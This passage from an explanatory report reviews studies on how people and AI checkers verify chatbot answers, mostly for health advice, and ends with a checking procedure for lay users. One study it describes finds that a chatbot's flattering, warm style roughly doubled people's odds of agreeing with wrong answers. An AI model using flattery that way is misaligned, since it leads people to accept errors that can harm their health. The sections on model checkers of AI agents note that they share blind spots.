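In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, 199 participants saw a chatbot's answers to six general-knowledge questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a Google search, or use any other site or AI tool, while a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

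Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on their habits. Eighty-two people opened at least one web page that was not an AI tool for every one of the six questions, while 63 opened no such page for any question. People with more trust in chatbots were less likely to open these pages. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

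People checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. This suspicion helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones. People who were more familiar with AI terms didn't check more often, yet they did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found. Hardly anyone used the links in the chatbot's answers, which made up only 1% of the ordinary pages people visited.

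Half the experiment's chatbot answers came in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm style did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they checked. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. The odds were also nearly twice as high when the chatbot was right, though that result just missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasize the result for wrong answers because agreeing with them is harmful, but warmth seems to have made people readier to agree in general.

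### Another AI or a web search?

People who visited more AI tools, such as other chatbots or the AI summaries in search engines, gave more correct answers. The number of ordinary web pages they visited made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI could be an alternative to searching the web, but their evidence is weak.

Participants who generally used more AI tools were more accurate, but individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used more tools. People who consult several AI tools may simply be better at finding information. The benefit was also significant only when the first chatbot was right. If a second AI helped at all, it probably did so by reassuring people about right answers, and there is little sign that it helped them notice wrong ones.

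The choice of questions put web search at a disadvantage. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, a 2001 study found that bottlenose dolphins recognized themselves in a mirror, and a 2006 study found the same for Asian elephants. The elephant study became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. A participant who searched could easily find the chatbot's mistake repeated, which is similar to having two checkers who miss the same errors. Searching for a common drug's usual dose would probably work better, because official sources are more likely to agree.

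The questions were not medical, and participants chose their own sources. To compare the sources fairly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a second chatbot, a web search or no check. The extension recorded which pages people opened but not their contents. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

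Few health studies have examined the same behaviour. The closest is Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, described in the previous section, in which people who saw an AI answer did far less searching of their own. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, searching reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people who searched were still less accurate than those who never saw an AI answer. The searches were self-reported, and because they were voluntary, the people who searched may have been more careful to begin with.

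In Bean and colleagues' study, people who mostly used search engines or the NHS website named relevant conditions more often than chatbot users. Both studies suggest that ordinary web pages are more useful for health questions than they were in Yazan and colleagues' quiz. Neither shows how often people with a wrong answer from a chatbot correct it by searching.

Searching online can also make people more likely to believe a false claim. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which it made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Someone who searches for a chatbot's exact claim, such as "bromide instead of chloride", may mainly find pages that use the same words. Searching for "is sodium bromide safe to eat" is more likely to find pages about the danger.

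### A traffic light for doctors

Software can give doctors a second opinion without making them look for it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of this idea with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician evaluated six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

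The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, followed by a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation. The percentage was the average confidence of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to the registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

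An average can hide a disagreement between the models. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75% and give a red light. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 70% average about 87% and give an orange light, even though one rating is 25 points below the other two. Showing the lowest rating beside the average would let the doctor see the disagreement.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be barely noticeable, or about as large as the 14 points by which flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

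The reported gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the signals helped with the wrong recommendations, the correct ones or both. If the signals made no difference on the three cases with correct recommendations, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. If the signals made physicians doubt correct recommendations and score five points lower on those cases, the gain on the other three was about 20. Or physicians may have gained equally on both by working more carefully. The researchers planned to compare cases with different signals, which would help settle this.

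It is also unclear which of the two cues worked. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI system performs, in a controlled study of 272 participants. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Telling people how well it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The light is therefore more likely than the general accuracy figure to have caused the physicians' gain, because it also concerned the particular case. But the light was based on three models' confidence, not their past performance, and a model can be confident and wrong in the cases where a doctor needs a warning.

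The light was only a partly independent check, because GPT-5.1 both wrote the recommendations and helped to rate them. The trial may have made this problem look smaller than it is, because the errors were added deliberately and GPT-5.1 might not have made them itself. In ordinary use, it would rate its own mistakes and would probably be more confident in them.

### Models as error detectors

A traffic light like this one depends on models recognizing wrong answers. Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 models that hospitals can run on their own computers, using the pairs of nearly identical clinical notes described earlier. Each model read each note separately and decided whether it contained an error. On average, 13 of the 15 models got both notes in a pair right less often than random guessing would.

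Three of the models show how this happens. The values of d′ are calculated from the average rates:

| | Wrong notes flagged | Correct notes passed | Both notes right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 0.5 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% | 0.6 |

Gemma 3-4B caught nearly every error because it flagged nearly every note. The other two models were about equally good at distinguishing notes with errors from notes without them, but one flagged more notes than the other. The share of notes a model flagged could also change with the language. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the notes in a Chinese test and 69% in a Japanese one.

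The models were better at finding the relevant sentence than at judging it. On one English test, Zhang and Beheshti examined the pairs in which a model had flagged both the correct note and the incorrect one. In about 70% of these pairs, the model quoted the sentence containing the error from the incorrect note. In many cases it also quoted the matching sentence from the correct note as an error. Such a model might still help by pointing a doctor to a sentence worth checking, provided the doctor doesn't treat its verdict as evidence.

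These results don't describe the best current models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs on one test, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15 others. Its d′ was about 1.0, slightly below Checker A's in the earlier example. Larger and newer models would probably do better still.

#### Combining rules with models

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested checkers on AI agents that look up results and order drugs and tests in a simulated medical record. Ghafouri took sequences of actions that were correct and put one fault into a copy of each, which produced 416 faulty sequences. A program with fixed rules checked them, and so did six language models, whose majority verdict counted as one checker:

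| Fault | Caught by rules | Caught by most models |
|---|---|---|
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Value misreported from the record | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types of fault | 71% | 87% |

Together the rules and the models caught 97%, slightly more than the roughly 96% expected if their misses had been independent. The models caught all the wrong codes, every one of which the rules had missed. Adding more models helped little. The best single model flagged faulty sequences 81 percentage points more often than correct ones, and using all six raised this gap only to about 85 points, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

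The information given to the models mattered even more. When they were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct sequences and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. They did much better when they were also given the agent's actions and the data from the medical record. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve results overall and lowered detection of misreported values by 18 points. The agent's explanation may have misled the models, as a fluent draft might mislead a doctor.

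The 97% is probably too favourable. Ghafouri chose the correct sequences partly because they had passed the same rules, so the rules could not wrongly flag them in this test. If 1% of sequences were faulty in practice, three quarters of the strongest model's warnings would be false alarms.

Most importantly, the experiment tested actions, not conversation. A program can look in the record to see whether an agent checked a patient's potassium before ordering more. It can't as easily decide whether a chatbot should have asked when a headache began, and it has no record to compare with what the patient typed. Ghafouri also cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which models noticed added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions, which is a serious weakness in a checker of health advice.

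Models from different companies may also share this kind of weakness. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test of 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were generally good at the final diagnosis but worse at keeping a broad list of possible diagnoses. A patient whose chatbot overlooked a possible cause could therefore ask a second chatbot and get the same incomplete answer.

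In the same article, the researcher Maximin Lange warns that clinicians who use AI to check AI will end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". This objection is fair when the checker has only the finished text, but less convincing when it can also use a medical record or fixed rules. It then has evidence that doesn't come from another model.

### Whether people learn from an AI checker

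An AI checker that corrects people's mistakes might also teach them to spot such mistakes on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, judged them again, and finally judged new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web, and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer.

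People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points after they talked to the chatbot about an item. But on new items, tested at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. The hit rate therefore fell without a matching fall in false alarms, which means that people's discrimination got worse and not only that their threshold shifted.

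Rani and colleagues suggest that AI help may weaken people's own ability to detect misinformation. Their evidence that people failed to learn is stronger than their evidence that the chatbot harmed this ability. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not significant. The larger decline appeared right after a long conversation, when people may have been tired or still expecting help. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the decline might have happened without it.

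How the chatbot helped may matter. At the start of sessions, people detected fake news better if the chatbot had more often asked them guiding questions, and worse if it had given the answer away immediately. These were exploratory correlations, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

The result could differ for health advice, because people may remember a fact, such as that a sudden severe headache needs urgent care, more easily than a general skill. Rani and colleagues also used only news items that the chatbot had already classified correctly, so their 21-point gain doesn't show what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

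### A procedure for lay users

Some symptoms leave no time for checking. People should call an ambulance or go to an emergency department for chest pain, trouble breathing, a sudden, very severe headache, sudden weakness on one side of the body, new confusion, a seizure, heavy bleeding, signs of a severe allergic reaction, or an immediate danger of suicide. This list is not complete, and anyone getting worse quickly also needs urgent help. Reassurance from a chatbot is no reason to wait, even if a second chatbot agrees. Someone who can't tell how urgent a problem is should phone a doctor or a nurse advice line instead of searching further.

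For other questions, these steps follow from the evidence, though nobody has tested them together:

1. **Decide what to check by what you would do with the answer.** Check anything that would lead you to take, stop or replace a medicine, change your diet sharply, or put off seeing a doctor. Do this even if the answer sounds right, because people's suspicions are a poor guide to which answers are wrong.
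2. **Use a different kind of source.** A pharmacist, the leaflet that comes with a medicine or a national health service's website is less likely to repeat a chatbot's mistake than another chatbot is. If two chatbots disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete. If they agree, they may both be wrong.
3. **Ask the question afresh.** Give your age, medicines, other conditions and all your symptoms, including when they started. Leave out the first answer until you have heard the second. Say what you plan to do as well, for example that you mean to eat the substitute you are asking about.
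4. **Compare the details that could hurt you.** Look at the dose, how soon to get help, and who should not follow the advice. If only one source gives a warning, find out whether it applies to you.
5. **Take a disagreement to a person.** Don't ask the first chatbot to settle it. Ask a pharmacist, nurse or doctor before you act, and if the sources disagree about urgency, follow the more urgent advice in the meantime.
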